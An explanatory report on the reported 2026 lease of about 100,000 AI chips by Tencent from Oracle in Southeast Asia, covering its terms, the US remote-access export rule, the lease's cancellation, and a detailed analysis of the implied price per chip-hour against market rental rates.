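# Tencent's $7 billion lease of Oracle AI chips in Southeast Asia, 2026: terms, price, export rules and cancellation

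## The two companies, the chips and the course of events

In 2026 the Chinese internet company Tencent reportedly signed a five-year lease on about 100,000 advanced AI chips in data centers that the American company Oracle operates in Southeast Asia. Oracle reportedly cancelled the lease, worth an estimated $7 billion, after US officials raised concerns about it. Both reports come from the Financial Times (FT), which cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not immediately verify the report of the lease, according to its story *China's Tencent leases 100,000 chips from Oracle to accelerate AI push* (2026). It also could not verify the report of the cancellation, according to its story in Business Standard, *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026). Reuters asked both companies and the White House about the cancellation but had no reply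 from any of them when it published that story.

### Tencent and Oracle

Tencent is based in Shenzhen, in the southern province of Guangdong, and its founder, Pony Ma, is still chief executive, according to ChinaTechNews' *Tencent Secures $7 Billion Oracle Cloud Deal to Access AI Chips* (2026). Its best-known product is WeChat, which more than a billion people use to send messages, pay bills and open small programs made by other companies. It is also one of the world's largest video game publishers. Tencent sells computing power as well as buying it, through a cloud business that rents out servers in China and abroad. That business added a third data center in Jakarta in 2025, according to Tencent Cloud (2025).

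Tencent makes a family of AI models called Hunyuan and has been spending to catch up with Chinese rivals. The Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026), summarizing the FT's first report, wrote that the latest Hunyuan model had improved greatly within a few months. Observers thought it could narrow the gap with DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models.

Oracle, a Texas-based company founded in 1977, made its fortune from database software used by banks, airlines and governments. It entered cloud computing later than Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and a few very large AI customers now drive its growth there. In July 2025 OpenAI agreed to lease 4.5 gigawatts of computing power from Oracle for about $30 billion a year. That was nearly three times the annual revenue of Oracle's data center infrastructure business at the time, according to w.media's *OpenAI to rent 4.5 GW of data center power from Oracle* (2025).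 The Tencent lease would have averaged about $1.4 billion a year, about a twentieth of the OpenAI deal. Oracle has paid for the expansion partly with borrowed money, according to Stan's *Oracle cancels $7B Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure, FT reports* (2026), and its shares had roughly halved in the year before the cancellation.

Oracle was already planning to expand in Southeast Asia. In 2024 it said it would spend $6.5 billion on data centers in Malaysia, where its services would include access to Nvidia chips (Evertiq). Amazon had pledged $6.2 billion for the same country (Fortune, 2024). Oracle also planned its first cloud center in Indonesia, on the island of Batam. It is unclear which of these sites, if any, would have served Tencent. Dina (2026), in *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal*, places the chips in several Oracle data centers in the region but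 does not name a country.

### What the chips do

An AI chip (also called an accelerator or GPU) is a processor built to train and run AI models, and most come from Nvidia. AI models rely almost entirely on multiplication and addition over large tables of numbers, and most of these calculations can be done at the same time. An AI chip therefore has thousands of simple arithmetic units working in parallel, while an ordinary processor has perhaps a few dozen more versatile cores. Very fast memory beside the arithmetic units supplies them with numbers quickly enough that they are seldom idle.

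Neither company has said which chips Tencent was renting, as Downing (2026) noted in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*. The count of 100,000 chips therefore leaves their total computing power uncertain by a factor of two or more. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, can do roughly a thousand trillion operations a second at the precision common in training, and the newer B200 can do a little more than twice that.

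A model is, physically, a file of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. Training is the process that sets them. The chips take a batch of text cut into short pieces, called tokens, and the model guesses each next token. The software measures how wrong the guesses were, works backward to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, and shifts every parameter slightly. Then it takes the next batch, and so on for weeks or months. A common rule of thumb for the cost is:

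training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

To illustrate the scale, if all 100,000 chips had been H100s working as a single machine at 40% of their rated speed, they would have performed about 10²⁶ operations in thirty days. By the rule of thumb, that is enough to train a model with a trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only the parameters in use count.

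That calculation assumes the chips would work as a single machine, which is doubtful. Chips that train one model together have to exchange corrections to it after every step, many times an hour, so developers want very fast connections between them and preferably one site. Tencent's chips were to be spread across several data centers. Companies can train a model across sites, but this takes more engineering and is usually slower, and Tencent may equally have planned to run a number of smaller jobs.

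Running a model, or inference, does not change its parameters. The chips pass a user's question through the model and produce the answer one token at a time, using about two operations per parameter per token. One answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, so the expense comes from the volume of requests. Tencent has a high volume, and the FT reported that it was adding AI agents across WeChat. An agent carries out a task in many steps and can use far more tokens than a chatbot uses for a reply. Because each request is independent and a small group of chips can hold a whole model, a company can spread inference across many buildings or countries.

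The same chips can train models and run them, and the two tasks now overlap somewhat. In much recent training, the model attempts problems, a program grades the attempts, and the software adjusts the model's parameters based on the grades, so a good share of what developers call training consists of running the model. Tencent's executives treated the two as separate uses of computing power. According to Dina, they said it would go first to training bigger Hunyuan models and then to running them, and that Tencent Cloud could later rent it out.

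### Renting instead of buying

An offshore lease is a contract to use computing power in a data center outside the customer's own country. Unlike a buyer, the customer does not import or own the chips, or provide a building with enough electricity and cooling for them. Oracle would have supplied the chips and Tencent would have paid to use them, with about 30% of the price due at the start. Smaller customers usually pay by the chip-hour, the use of one chip for one hour, and analysts convert large contracts into chip-hours to compare them.

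The cloud company may also rent space in a building that another company runs. On Batam, Oracle was to rent space from DayOne, a data center operator based in Singapore, as the only tenant on certain plots, according to The Exchange Asia's *Oracle Advances Indonesia Cloud Strategy with DayOne Partnership*. In such an arrangement, one company runs the building, a second owns or controls the servers, and a third, perhaps in another country, decides what they compute.

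Neither Tencent nor Oracle has published the technical details of their contract, but large cloud leases mostly work alike. The provider reserves a block of servers, and the customer logs in to them over a network. The customer's engineers can install their own software, copy in their data and start jobs from anywhere, which for Tencent could have meant an office in Shenzhen. When a training run finishes, they can copy the resulting file of parameters to any machine. The provider keeps the power on, replaces broken parts and manages the network. It can see how heavily the chips are used and how much data goes in and out, but it usually does not look at what the customer is computing.

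For most practical purposes, a company that rents chips can do what an owner can. But it cannot move the chips, take them apart or resell them, and it keeps nothing when the contract ends. The provider can also cut off the renter's access, so a government that wants to stop the customer can go to the provider, as US officials did here.

Tencent had used rented chips before it dealt with Oracle. Wccftech, relaying an earlier FT report, described contracts worth more than $1.2 billion with Datasection, a Japanese neocloud (a company that mainly rents out AI chips). The contracts covered a significant portion of Datasection's 15,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors, the generation that includes the B200. Tencent dealt with Datasection through a third party.

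Leasing chips abroad appealed to a Chinese company largely because of US export controls, which require a license to send certain goods, software or technology to certain places, users or uses. These rules restrict sales of the best AI chips to China. Until November 2026 they treated renting the same chips abroad differently, and according to the FT they permitted leases like Tencent's.

### The course of events

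The dates below come from the public record. For the lease itself, most are the dates of newspaper reports.

- October 2022: The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, begins a series of restrictions on advanced chips for China. It has widened them since, "albeit in fits and starts", in the words of Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the newest of them.
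- 2026, day and month not public: Tencent and Oracle sign the lease.
- 30 September 2026: The FT reports the lease. InfoQuest, writing from Thailand, dates the article 1 October, and the gap is probably a matter of time zones. Most other coverage follows between 1 and 5 October.
- 4 November 2026: The FT reports that Oracle has cancelled the lease. Neither Reuters nor Stan gives a date for the cancellation itself.
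- 15 or 16 November 2026: BIS releases its remote access rule, which covers computing power that data centers supply to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, China among them. BIS (2026) dated its announcement the 15th. Morrison Foerster gives the 16th as the day of filing, and the law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), also uses the 16th.
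- 19 November 2026: The rule appears in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and takes effect the same day. It is an interim final rule, meaning that it binds companies while the public is still commenting on it, in this case until 19 January 2027.

Dina, closer to the FT's own wording, says only that Tencent and Oracle signed the lease "this year". Other coverage can give the impression that they signed in October. ChinaTechNews wrote on 5 October that Tencent "has executed" the agreement, which makes the signing sound like that week's news. A month later Reuters wrote that the FT had "reported last month that Tencent signed" the lease, but "last month" is when the FT published its report.

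There is some evidence for an earlier date. According to InfoQuest, the FT reported that the lease payment had reduced Tencent's free cash flow (the cash its operations bring in, less its capital spending) in its second-quarter results. The second quarter ended on 30 June. If Tencent had already paid Oracle a large sum by then, the two companies had most likely signed by then too, at least three months before the deal became public. This inference could be wrong, because companies sometimes pay a deposit before they settle a final contract, and the detail about the payment, like the rest of the story, became public through the FT's report. But a signing in the first half of the year fits what is known better than one in October. The date also matters for judging the price, since rental rates for AI chips were rising during 2026 and a contract signed in spring should be compared with spring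 rates.

Oracle had dropped the lease at least eleven days before BIS released the remote access rule in November and at least fifteen days before the rule took effect, so the rule cannot have voided the contract. BIS said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centers in third countries, which is close to what Tencent had arranged. The rule also addresses earlier arrangements to some extent, making what Morrison Foerster calls several "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centers that Chinese companies were already using remotely.

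## What the reports say about the contract

Almost everything known about the contract comes from two FT articles. The first cited two people familiar with the matter, according to InfoQuest. Neither Reuters nor The Next Web had verified that article, Dina wrote. Nobody has published the contract, and neither company had confirmed the deal by 9 October, when *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent* (Patrizio, 2026) summarized the terms. Many outlets repeated the terms, but nearly all relied on the same two articles, so their agreement doesn't confirm them.

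### The reported terms

The lease was for five years, according to every report that gives its length. That is long for AI chips, since Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every year. Tencent's earlier lease from the Japanese neocloud Datasection was for three years with optional extensions, according to Benzinga (2025). It is unclear whether Tencent could have extended the Oracle lease, or whether the five years began at signing or when the chips began operating.

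The price is less certain. Dina gives "about $7bn", and the November Reuters story in Business Standard gives "an estimated $7 billion". "Estimated" could mean the FT's sources were working from memory, or the total depended on how many chips Oracle delivered and when. No account specifies whether the sum included storage, networking and support, which cloud companies sometimes bill separately.

Dina, InfoQuest and both Reuters stories put the number of chips at about 100,000. EconoTimes' *Oracle Drops Proposed $7 Billion Tencent AI Chip Lease After U.S. Concerns* (2026) has "as many as 100,000", which would make that figure a maximum. The difference affects any estimate of the price per chip-hour, because if $7 billion had covered only 80,000 chips, each would have cost 25% more. EconoTimes published its story the day after the FT reported the cancellation and attributed it to two people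 familiar with the plan, without mentioning the FT. It reads like a loose paraphrase of the FT's story, so "about" is the safer wording.

Reuters wrote that the chips were unavailable in China because of curbs by Washington and Beijing. EconoTimes probably garbled this point when it wrote that the arrangement "excluded use in China" because of measures by the two governments. Its wording suggests a clause in the contract, perhaps one that barred Tencent from serving Chinese users with the chips, but no other account mentions one.

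The accounts agree that Tencent was to use several Oracle data centers in Southeast Asia and pay about 30% of the contract's value upfront. Patrizio calculates the upfront payment at roughly $2.1 billion, with the rest due over the five-year term.

Tencent's accounts offer some indirect support for the upfront payment reported by the FT, but they do not show that any money went to Oracle. In the second quarter, Tencent's free cash flow was minus 13.8 billion yuan, or $2.06 billion. Its chief financial officer, John Lo, blamed heavy spending on AI infrastructure and prepayments for computing power, according to Dina. The amount's closeness to 30% of $7 billion is probably a coincidence, because many other receipts and payments went into the total. In the third quarter, free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan, and would have been plus 16.9 billion without prepayments, according to the Chinese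 blog 卫夕指北 (2026), in *小微日活3000万*. Prepayments therefore came to about 86 billion yuan, or roughly $13 billion, in three months. That is six times the reported Oracle payment, so Tencent was clearly prepaying other suppliers too.

Dina and Patrizio call the lease Tencent's largest overseas deal with an American provider, while InfoQuest and Stan call it Tencent's largest overseas lease of any kind. The first Reuters story can be read either way. Both claims may be true, since the Datasection contracts, the only others with a reported value, were worth a little over $1.2 billion. But Tencent had $13 billion of prepayments in one quarter, so it may have had other large foreign leases that never became public, which makes the narrower claim easier to defend.

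The accounts also differ on whether the two companies had a contract. Dina and both Reuters stories say that Tencent signed. EconoTimes calls the lease "proposed", and so does Business Standard in its subheading, directly above a Reuters text that says "signed". The difference matters because a company that cancels a signed contract may owe a refund or damages, while one that drops a proposal usually owes nothing. A signed contract is more likely, because Reuters took the word from the FT and a large upfront payment normally follows a signature. "Proposed" may be a loose word for a deal that the companies never carried out.

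The Russian site ServerNews, in *Oracle отказалась от облачной ИИ-сделки с Tencent, лишившись многомиллиардного контракта* (2026), cites the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics for the claim that the deal ended only weeks after the signing. This is hard to reconcile with InfoQuest's report that the lease had already reduced Tencent's second-quarter cash flow. The "weeks" were probably counted from the FT's first article.

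### What was never disclosed

Several terms that would normally fill most of such a contract are missing from all the accounts:

- The chip model. Most commentators assumed Nvidia, but Oracle also rents out chips made by AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, as Patrizio noted.
- The countries. Malaysia and Indonesia are candidates, but no report places the chips in either.
- The start date and delivery schedule. Dina wrote in October that the chips "sit in" Oracle's data centers, as if Oracle had already installed them. The November stories say that the lease "would have" given Tencent access, which suggests that Tencent had not begun to use them. Neither wording settles the matter.
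- The terms for ending the contract early, including what would happen to the upfront payment. On 18 November Tencent's management told analysts that the company had left some prepaid computing contracts, according to 卫夕指北. James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, said on the same call that prepayments might even reverse in some quarters, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). A refund from Oracle would fit both remarks, but neither account mentions Oracle.
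- Whether Tencent could sublet the chips. Its executives had said that Tencent Cloud might eventually rent out new computing power, but they were speaking of its capacity in general. Tencent was already in that business: in its third-quarter results, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026), it credited part of its cloud growth to a decision to devote more computing power to GPU rental and to running models for customers. Had the Oracle lease allowed this, the companies using the chips might have included some that Oracle had never dealt with.

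### How a reserved-capacity contract works

A customer that wants tens of thousands of AI chips has to reserve them, often before the provider has bought them or finished the building to house them, because no provider keeps that many idle. A small customer can rent chips by the hour, but sometimes none will be available. Large reservations tend to follow a common pattern, although Oracle's terms for Tencent may have been unusual in some respects.

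The provider reserves the servers for one customer for the whole term, and the customer pays whether or not it uses them, an arrangement known as take-or-pay. On the reported terms, Tencent would have owed an average of $1.4 billion a year even if it had left every chip idle. If it had used the chips only half the time, each hour of use would have cost twice the contract rate.

A prepayment is usually an advance on later bills, not an extra fee. If Oracle had credited Tencent's prepayment evenly over the five years, the average monthly charge would have fallen from about $117 million to about $82 million. The provider gets cash to buy equipment and some protection in case the customer defaults. The customer may get a lower rate or earlier delivery, but it risks the provider failing to deliver or being slow to return the money.

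Providers usually deliver an order of 100,000 chips in blocks, as each building gets electricity and each shipment of servers arrives, and the customer tests a block before it starts paying for it. The schedule affects how much computing the customer gets. If the five years had begun at signing and Oracle had delivered the chips at a steady pace over the first year, Tencent would have had, on average, half the chips in that year and 10% fewer chip-hours over the whole term than the headline figures imply. Tencent would have avoided this loss if each block had its own five-year term.

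These contracts also tend to guarantee that the chips will work for a minimum share of the time, and the provider owes the customer credits if they don't. With so many chips, breakdowns are routine. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have nearly fifty a day.

### Electricity and scale

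The power needed depends on the chip model, which has not been disclosed. Nvidia's specifications list a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s and about 14.3 kilowatts for one with eight B200s. Both figures include the server's ordinary processors, memory and fans. The last column below adds an assumed 30% for cooling, network equipment and losses in the building, a reasonable figure for a new data center in a hot climate.

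| Chip | Power per chip, with its share of the server | 100,000 chips | With 30% added for the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.3 kW | 128 MW | 166 MW |
| B200 | 1.8 kW | 179 MW | 232 MW |

With B200s, Tencent would have used about 40% more electricity than with H100s and had more than twice the computing power. Either way, the chips would have used about a fifth of the output of a large nuclear reactor.

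A Texas project gives a rough check on the table's estimate. According to the Financial Times' *Sources* (2025), Oracle planned to buy about 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for a 1.2-gigawatt data center and lease them to OpenAI. That comes to 3 kilowatts per chip, or 300 megawatts for 100,000 chips. This is higher than the table's estimate partly because a site's rated power includes a reserve that the chips seldom use. The 400,000 could also refer to GB200 units, each of which joins two AI chips to an ordinary processor. But that would leave only 1.5 kilowatts per AI chip, less than Nvidia's server ratings even before cooling, so 3 kilowatts is more likely. A range of 165 to 300 megawatts covers the plausible cases.

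The order was large for 2026 but far from a record. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had already put 100,000 H100s into a single site in Memphis in 2024, and the Texas project was to have four times as many chips as the Tencent lease. OpenAI's wider agreement with Oracle covers 4.5 gigawatts, which The Information described as enough to power several large cities. The lease would have needed 4% to 7% of that. *AMD to Provide 50,000 AI Chips to Oracle in 2026* (Sun, 2025) reports that the first stage of Oracle's planned AMD cluster was to open with 50,000 chips in the third quarter of 2026, half as many as in the lease.

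DIGITIMES reported in August 2026 that Tencent had received about 10,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips in China, a tenth of the number it was to rent from Oracle. The Oracle order was also more than six times Datasection's total stock of chips.

### Why several sites are not one cluster

Chip counts overstate how useful the Tencent lease would have been for training a single large model, because its chips were to be spread across more than one site, while the Memphis chips were all to be at one site and the Texas chips at another. The separation would hardly have mattered for inference, but training is harder to divide between sites.

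The difficulty comes partly from the volume of data. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes per correction, the chips exchange 2 terabytes of corrections after each step. Each H100 in a large cluster typically has its own network connection of 400 gigabits per second, so 25,000 of them, a quarter of Tencent's reported total, have a combined capacity of 10,000 terabits per second. A very good long-distance link might carry 10 terabits per second, a thousandth as much, and would take 1.6 seconds to send the corrections one way. A training step may take only several seconds, so the chips could spend a good part of their time waiting.

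Distance also causes delay. A signal in optical fiber takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers, roughly the distance from Kuala Lumpur to Jakarta, and about half a microsecond to cross a 100-meter hall. A 5-millisecond delay is negligible for a correction made once every few seconds. But a model this large does not fit on one chip, and the chips that share a copy of it must exchange partial results many times within each step, so they need to be close together, usually in the same rack or at least the same building.

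Engineers can work around some of this. They can keep each copy of the model within one site and send only the corrections between sites, doing part of the transfer while other calculations run. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers in 2023, though on its own chips and its own very fast network. In the same year, researchers at Google DeepMind described a method, DiLoCo, in which each group of chips trains alone for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. It cuts the traffic several hundredfold, but the copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make training less efficient.

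Tencent's ability to use such methods would have depended on the connections between Oracle's sites, and nothing about those connections is public. Without such methods, its largest training run would have been limited to the chips at its largest site. If the chips had been 100,000 H100s split equally among four sites, a run that takes one month on all of them would have taken four months at one site. Each site would have had 25,000 chips, which is closer to Datasection's 15,000 than to the size of the project in Texas.

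## What the lease cost per chip-hour, and how prices were moving

The reported totals imply a price per chip-hour:

$7 billion ÷ (100,000 chips × 5 years × 8,760 hours) ≈ $1.60 per chip-hour

Downing put this price at 43% below standard rental rates for an H100, which implies a standard rate of about $2.80 per chip-hour. Such a large discount would be surprising in 2026, when providers had more customers than chips and were raising prices. But the chips may not have been H100s, and a five-year contract normally costs less per hour than the shorter rentals behind most published rates.

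### How far the figure could move

The inputs are round numbers. If "about $7 billion" means $6.5 billion to $7.5 billion, and "about 100,000" chips means 95,000 to 105,000, the price was between $1.41 and $1.80 per chip-hour. *砸鍋賣鐵也要拚AI！騰訊簽史上最大約租雲端算力 鉅額財務壓力也沒在怕* (2026), from the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN, gives "more than" $7 billion, which would raise the price. ServerNews' *Tencent арендовала 100 тыс. чипов у Oracle чтобы ускорить развитие своих ИИ-систем* (2026) gives "more than" 100,000 chips, which would lower it. Both outlets were probably paraphrasing the FT.

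The price per chip-hour also depends on the timing of deliveries and payments. If the chips arrived gradually over the first year, Tencent would lose 10% of the chip-hours, and the price would rise to about $1.78.

The upfront payment also makes the lease more expensive than it looks, because Tencent would have given up the use of $2.1 billion for years. Suppose Tencent paid the remaining $4.9 billion in five equal year-end payments of $980 million, and assume a discount rate of 8% a year. Those payments would be worth $3.91 billion at signing, making the whole contract worth $6.01 billion. With nothing upfront, five equal year-end payments of $1.51 billion would have the same total value. Divided by 876 million chip-hours a year, that is $1.72 per chip-hour.

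The 8% rate is an assumption, but it is within the range lenders were charging for such projects. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, a large American neocloud, paid 5.9% on a loan backed by a contract with Meta and about 10% on unbacked bonds. Those two rates would give $1.69 and $1.75 per chip-hour.

| Assumption | Price per chip-hour |
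|---|---|
| All chips available from the first day, level payments | $1.60 |
| 30% upfront, the rest in five year-end payments, money at 8% | $1.72 |
| Chips arrive evenly over the first year | $1.78 |
| Both the upfront payment and the gradual delivery | $1.94 |
| 80,000 chips instead of 100,000 | $2.00 |

Even $1.94 is 31% below $2.80. But $1.60 is usually the fairer figure to compare with other contracts, because many customers were prepaying in 2026 and quoted rates seldom account for prepayment.

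### Rental prices up to October 2026

Rental prices for the same AI chip vary widely. In July 2026, an H100 cost as little as $1.38 an hour on marketplaces and small clouds and about $12 at the largest cloud companies, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026). Oracle's list price was $10.75, according to *Oracle Cloud (OCI) GPU Pricing 2026*, a guide by its competitor Thunder Compute. Tencent's implied price was 85% below Oracle's list price, but a customer that orders 100,000 chips for five years does not pay list price.

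Several indices narrow the range, though they measure different things. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published *The Great GPU Shortage*, surveys more than 100 providers and customers every month about one-year contracts, and also helps arrange rentals. The Ornn index that the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz cited in April tracks the spot market, where customers rent whatever is free at the current price. The technology site Digital Citizen gave approximate rates from rental market data. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of completed rentals with the median of 36 advertised rates. Nishball and colleagues gave contract prices for the GB300, a system that combines Nvidia's B300 chips with ordinary processors.

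| Date | Chip | Kind of price | Per chip-hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | H100 | One-year contracts | $1.70 | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | H100 | One-year contracts | $2.35 | SemiAnalysis |
| Early March 2026 | B200 | Spot | $2.31 | Tunguz |
| Late April 2026 | B200 | Spot | $4.95 | Tunguz |
| July 2026 | GB300 | One-year contracts | $6.75 | Nishball and colleagues |
| July 2026 | GB300 | Six-year fixed price | About $4.00 | Nishball and colleagues |
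| August 2026 | B200 | Market reports | $5.50 to $5.80 | Digital Citizen |
| 16 October 2026 | H100 | Completed rentals | $2.74 | EconoTimes |
| Mid-October 2026 | H100 | Advertised, on demand | $3.53 | EconoTimes |

The rental price of an H100 rose about 60% in a year, from $1.70 to $2.74 per chip-hour. One price comes from a survey of contracts and the other from an index of completed rentals, so the exact percentage means little, but every measure went up. According to SemiAnalysis, most of the industry had expected until late 2025 that H100 rents would fall considerably as the newer Blackwell chips arrived. By early 2026, some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years before.

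B200 price levels are much less certain. Digital Citizen put the chip at just under $5 an hour in January, while the Ornn index had it at less than half of that in early March. Digital Citizen may have used advertised rates. The Ornn index then more than doubled in six weeks, and the gap between the B200 and the older H200 widened from $0.28 to $1.80. These figures imply an H200 price of about $2.03 in early March and $3.15 in late April.

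A single index can also be misleading on a given day. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an anonymous guide that favors Silicon Data's index over Ornn's, reports that Ornn's H100 index jumped to about $3.20 in late May and then dropped to $2.63, while Silicon Data's rose gradually to $2.64. The Tencent lease looks 50% cheaper than the market when compared with the Ornn peak, and about 39% cheaper when compared with either closing figure.

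Advertised rates tend to be higher than what large customers pay. Providers post a fixed price for on-demand rental and change it only when nearly all their chips are busy or too many are idle. The index of completed rentals gives more weight to large rentals, where customers bargain. The lease price was 55% below advertised rates in mid-October and 42% below the index of completed rentals, which is very close to Downing's figure.

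Chips were scarcer than the prices suggest. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s early in the year, half of the providers it asked had none left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Oracle could not have filled an order for 100,000 chips from idle capacity.

### Purchase prices

Unlike a purchase price, a rental rate includes electricity, the building, the network and repairs as well as the equipment, so the two can move separately. The rental rate for Nvidia's H100 rose after the company released better chips, although such releases normally make older machines cheaper to buy.

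Purchase prices are harder to find, because Nvidia does not publish them and most customers buy whole servers. Tencent's earlier supplier, the Japanese neocloud Datasection, bought 5,000 B200s for $272 million, or about $54,400 each, according to an article republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. That price probably included the servers around the chips. Datasection had a three-year contract worth $406 million for the same chips, or about $3.09 per chip-hour.

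Servers became more expensive in 2026, largely because memory prices rose. In the first quarter, contract prices for two common types of memory were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier, according to SemiAnalysis. By July the price of DRAM, the working memory in almost every computer, had risen tenfold in a year, according to Blockworks' *Friday Charts*. Server makers raised prices by more than the increase in their parts costs to protect their margins.

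### Why rents rose

Higher server prices pushed up rents indirectly. Some providers concluded that new equipment would no longer earn them enough and delayed or dropped their plans, so fewer chips came onto the market. Companies that already owned H100s could then charge more, even though their chips had not cost them any more.

Meanwhile, demand was growing fast. SemiAnalysis pointed to AI agents as the most visible cause, along with programs that generate images and video. Anthropic, which sells a coding agent called Claude Code, nearly tripled its annualized revenue in a quarter, from $9 billion to more than $25 billion. Higher prices did little to reduce demand, because companies that earn several times what they spend on tokens will keep paying as rents go up.

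Tunguz linked the jumps in the B200's price to new models, noting that every major release since September 2025 had come before or during a jump. This is weaker evidence, because AI companies release major models so often that a price rise at almost any time would fall close to a release.

Nvidia could not simply make more chips, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them, was short of capacity on its most advanced production lines. Makers of high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory that sits beside the processor, were also short of capacity. Joining the processor and memory requires advanced packaging, which few factories can do at scale. A shortage at any of these stages delays the finished chip.

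Nishball and colleagues found that lending had become another obstacle by the middle of the year. Lenders were reluctant to finance a neocloud unless a financially strong customer had signed up for about five years, so most neoclouds looked for such customers. The few that still offered one-year contracts could ask for up to the full price in advance. This raised short-term rates in particular, and most published rates are short-term.

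### Why Tencent's price might have been low

The length of the contract could account for most of the gap. In July, a GB300 cost about $4.00 an hour on a six-year fixed-price contract, 41% less than the $6.75 on a one-year contract. Providers expect rents to fall as better chips appear, so a long fixed price is roughly the average of a high rent now and the lower rents they expect later. If the same 41% discount applied to the H100, October's price of $2.74 an hour would fall to $1.62, almost exactly the implied price of the lease.

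The match is this close partly by luck. Rents for a chip that went on sale in 2022 may not fall in the same way as rents for a new one, and a five-year price should be a little higher than a six-year price. But the calculation shows that comparing the lease with short rentals, as Downing's headline figure appears to do, can produce an apparent discount of about 40% even when the customer is paying the going rate.

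The gap shrinks further if Tencent signed in the first half of 2026, as seems likely. One-year H100 contracts passed $2 only in late January. The lease was 20% cheaper than that rate and 32% cheaper than March's $2.35. Applying the long-term discount to the March rate gives $1.39, which is less than Tencent's rate. So if the chips were H100s, Tencent may not have been paying less than the market price for a long-term lease.

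Volume probably mattered much less. Only very large customers already sign contracts of four or five years, and they typically take 50 or 100 megawatts at a time, or about 24,000 to 48,000 GB300 chips. In a shortage, a provider may also find it harder to fill a huge order than a small one. In June, Backlist, a site that ranks links, carried an estimate that a customer paying $920 million a month for 110,000 chips was paying roughly $11.50 per chip-hour, seven times Tencent's implied price. That deal was apparently for GB200s, and the price may have covered much more than the chips, but the customer clearly did not get a low rate just by ordering in bulk.

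The upfront payment was also worth too little to make up the difference between $1.60 and $2.80 per chip-hour. At a discount rate of 8% a year, it was worth 12 cents per chip-hour, a tenth of the difference. Oracle might have valued early money more highly because it was short of cash, with negative free cash flow for several quarters, according to Dina. But even at 15% a year, the payment would have been worth only 24 cents. The rate would have had to be about 64% a year to make up the whole difference.

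Oracle may have had other reasons to accept a low price. In October 2025, when H100 rents were near their low, Sun (2025) reported that cloud companies, including Oracle, had offered big discounts on chip rentals to win very large deals. By spring 2026, customers were agreeing to prepay more than 20% on long contracts, which had been unusual. A large prepayment may by then have been necessary to get the chips at all.

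The chip model has a larger effect than any of these. At the July price of $4.00 per chip-hour, 100,000 GB300s would have cost $17.5 billion over five years. Nvidia guarantees some neoclouds a minimum rent, and Nishball and colleagues estimated that a guarantee at the low end would average $2.36 over six years. They expected a neocloud renting out GB300s at that price to break even or make a small loss. Oracle's costs may have been lower than a neocloud's, but at $1.60, a third below the guaranteed price, it would almost certainly have lost money. If the reported totals are right, Tencent was not renting GB300s on ordinary commercial terms.

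The price is also hard to reconcile with the chips being B200s. Tencent would have paid Oracle $70,000 per chip over the five years, worth about $60,100 at signing. If Oracle had paid what Datasection paid for its B200s, it would have had $5,700 per chip left for electricity, rent, repairs, staff and other costs. At 2.3 kilowatts per chip and an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity alone would have cost $8,100, also valued at signing. Oracle could have made a profit only if it had bought the chips for much less or if they had still been valuable after five years.

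The Oracle price also looks low next to Tencent's earlier lease of Datasection's B200s, which worked out at $3.09 per chip-hour, nearly twice as much, even though that contract predates the 2026 price rises. Datasection's contract should cost more per hour because it runs for three years rather than five, and the company dealt with Tencent through a partner that presumably took a share, but these differences are unlikely to double the price.

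H100s or H200s fit much better. Electricity for an H100 would have cost Oracle about 17 cents an hour on the same assumptions. If Oracle had owned the chips for some time, it might also have recovered much of their price. It may have had older chips in the region, because it had built a large business in the Malaysian state of Johor around ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, according to SemiAnalysis. But there is no sign in any account that ByteDance was giving any up.

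Tencent had little obvious reason to lease older chips until 2031. It had already rented Blackwell chips abroad, and ByteDance had arranged to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia in March 2026, according to ServerNews. The FT's sources described the Oracle chips as advanced and unavailable in China. That description fits Blackwell best, but it also fits the H100, which US rules have kept out of China since 2022. The chips could also be AMD's, which often rent for less than Nvidia's because fewer developers have software ready for them.

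The totals may also be wrong. For the price to be $2.80 per chip-hour, the lease would have had to cover only 57,000 chips or cost $12.3 billion, and either difference is too large to come from rounding. The $7 billion could have been a minimum commitment or left out some services.

Counting the chips differently could more easily produce a large error. Each B200 contains two pieces of silicon that work as one chip, and in 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for counting them as two GPUs. If the FT's sources had counted that way, Tencent would have been renting 50,000 B200s at $3.20 an hour each, close to what Datasection charged. No account of the lease mentions this, so it is only a guess.

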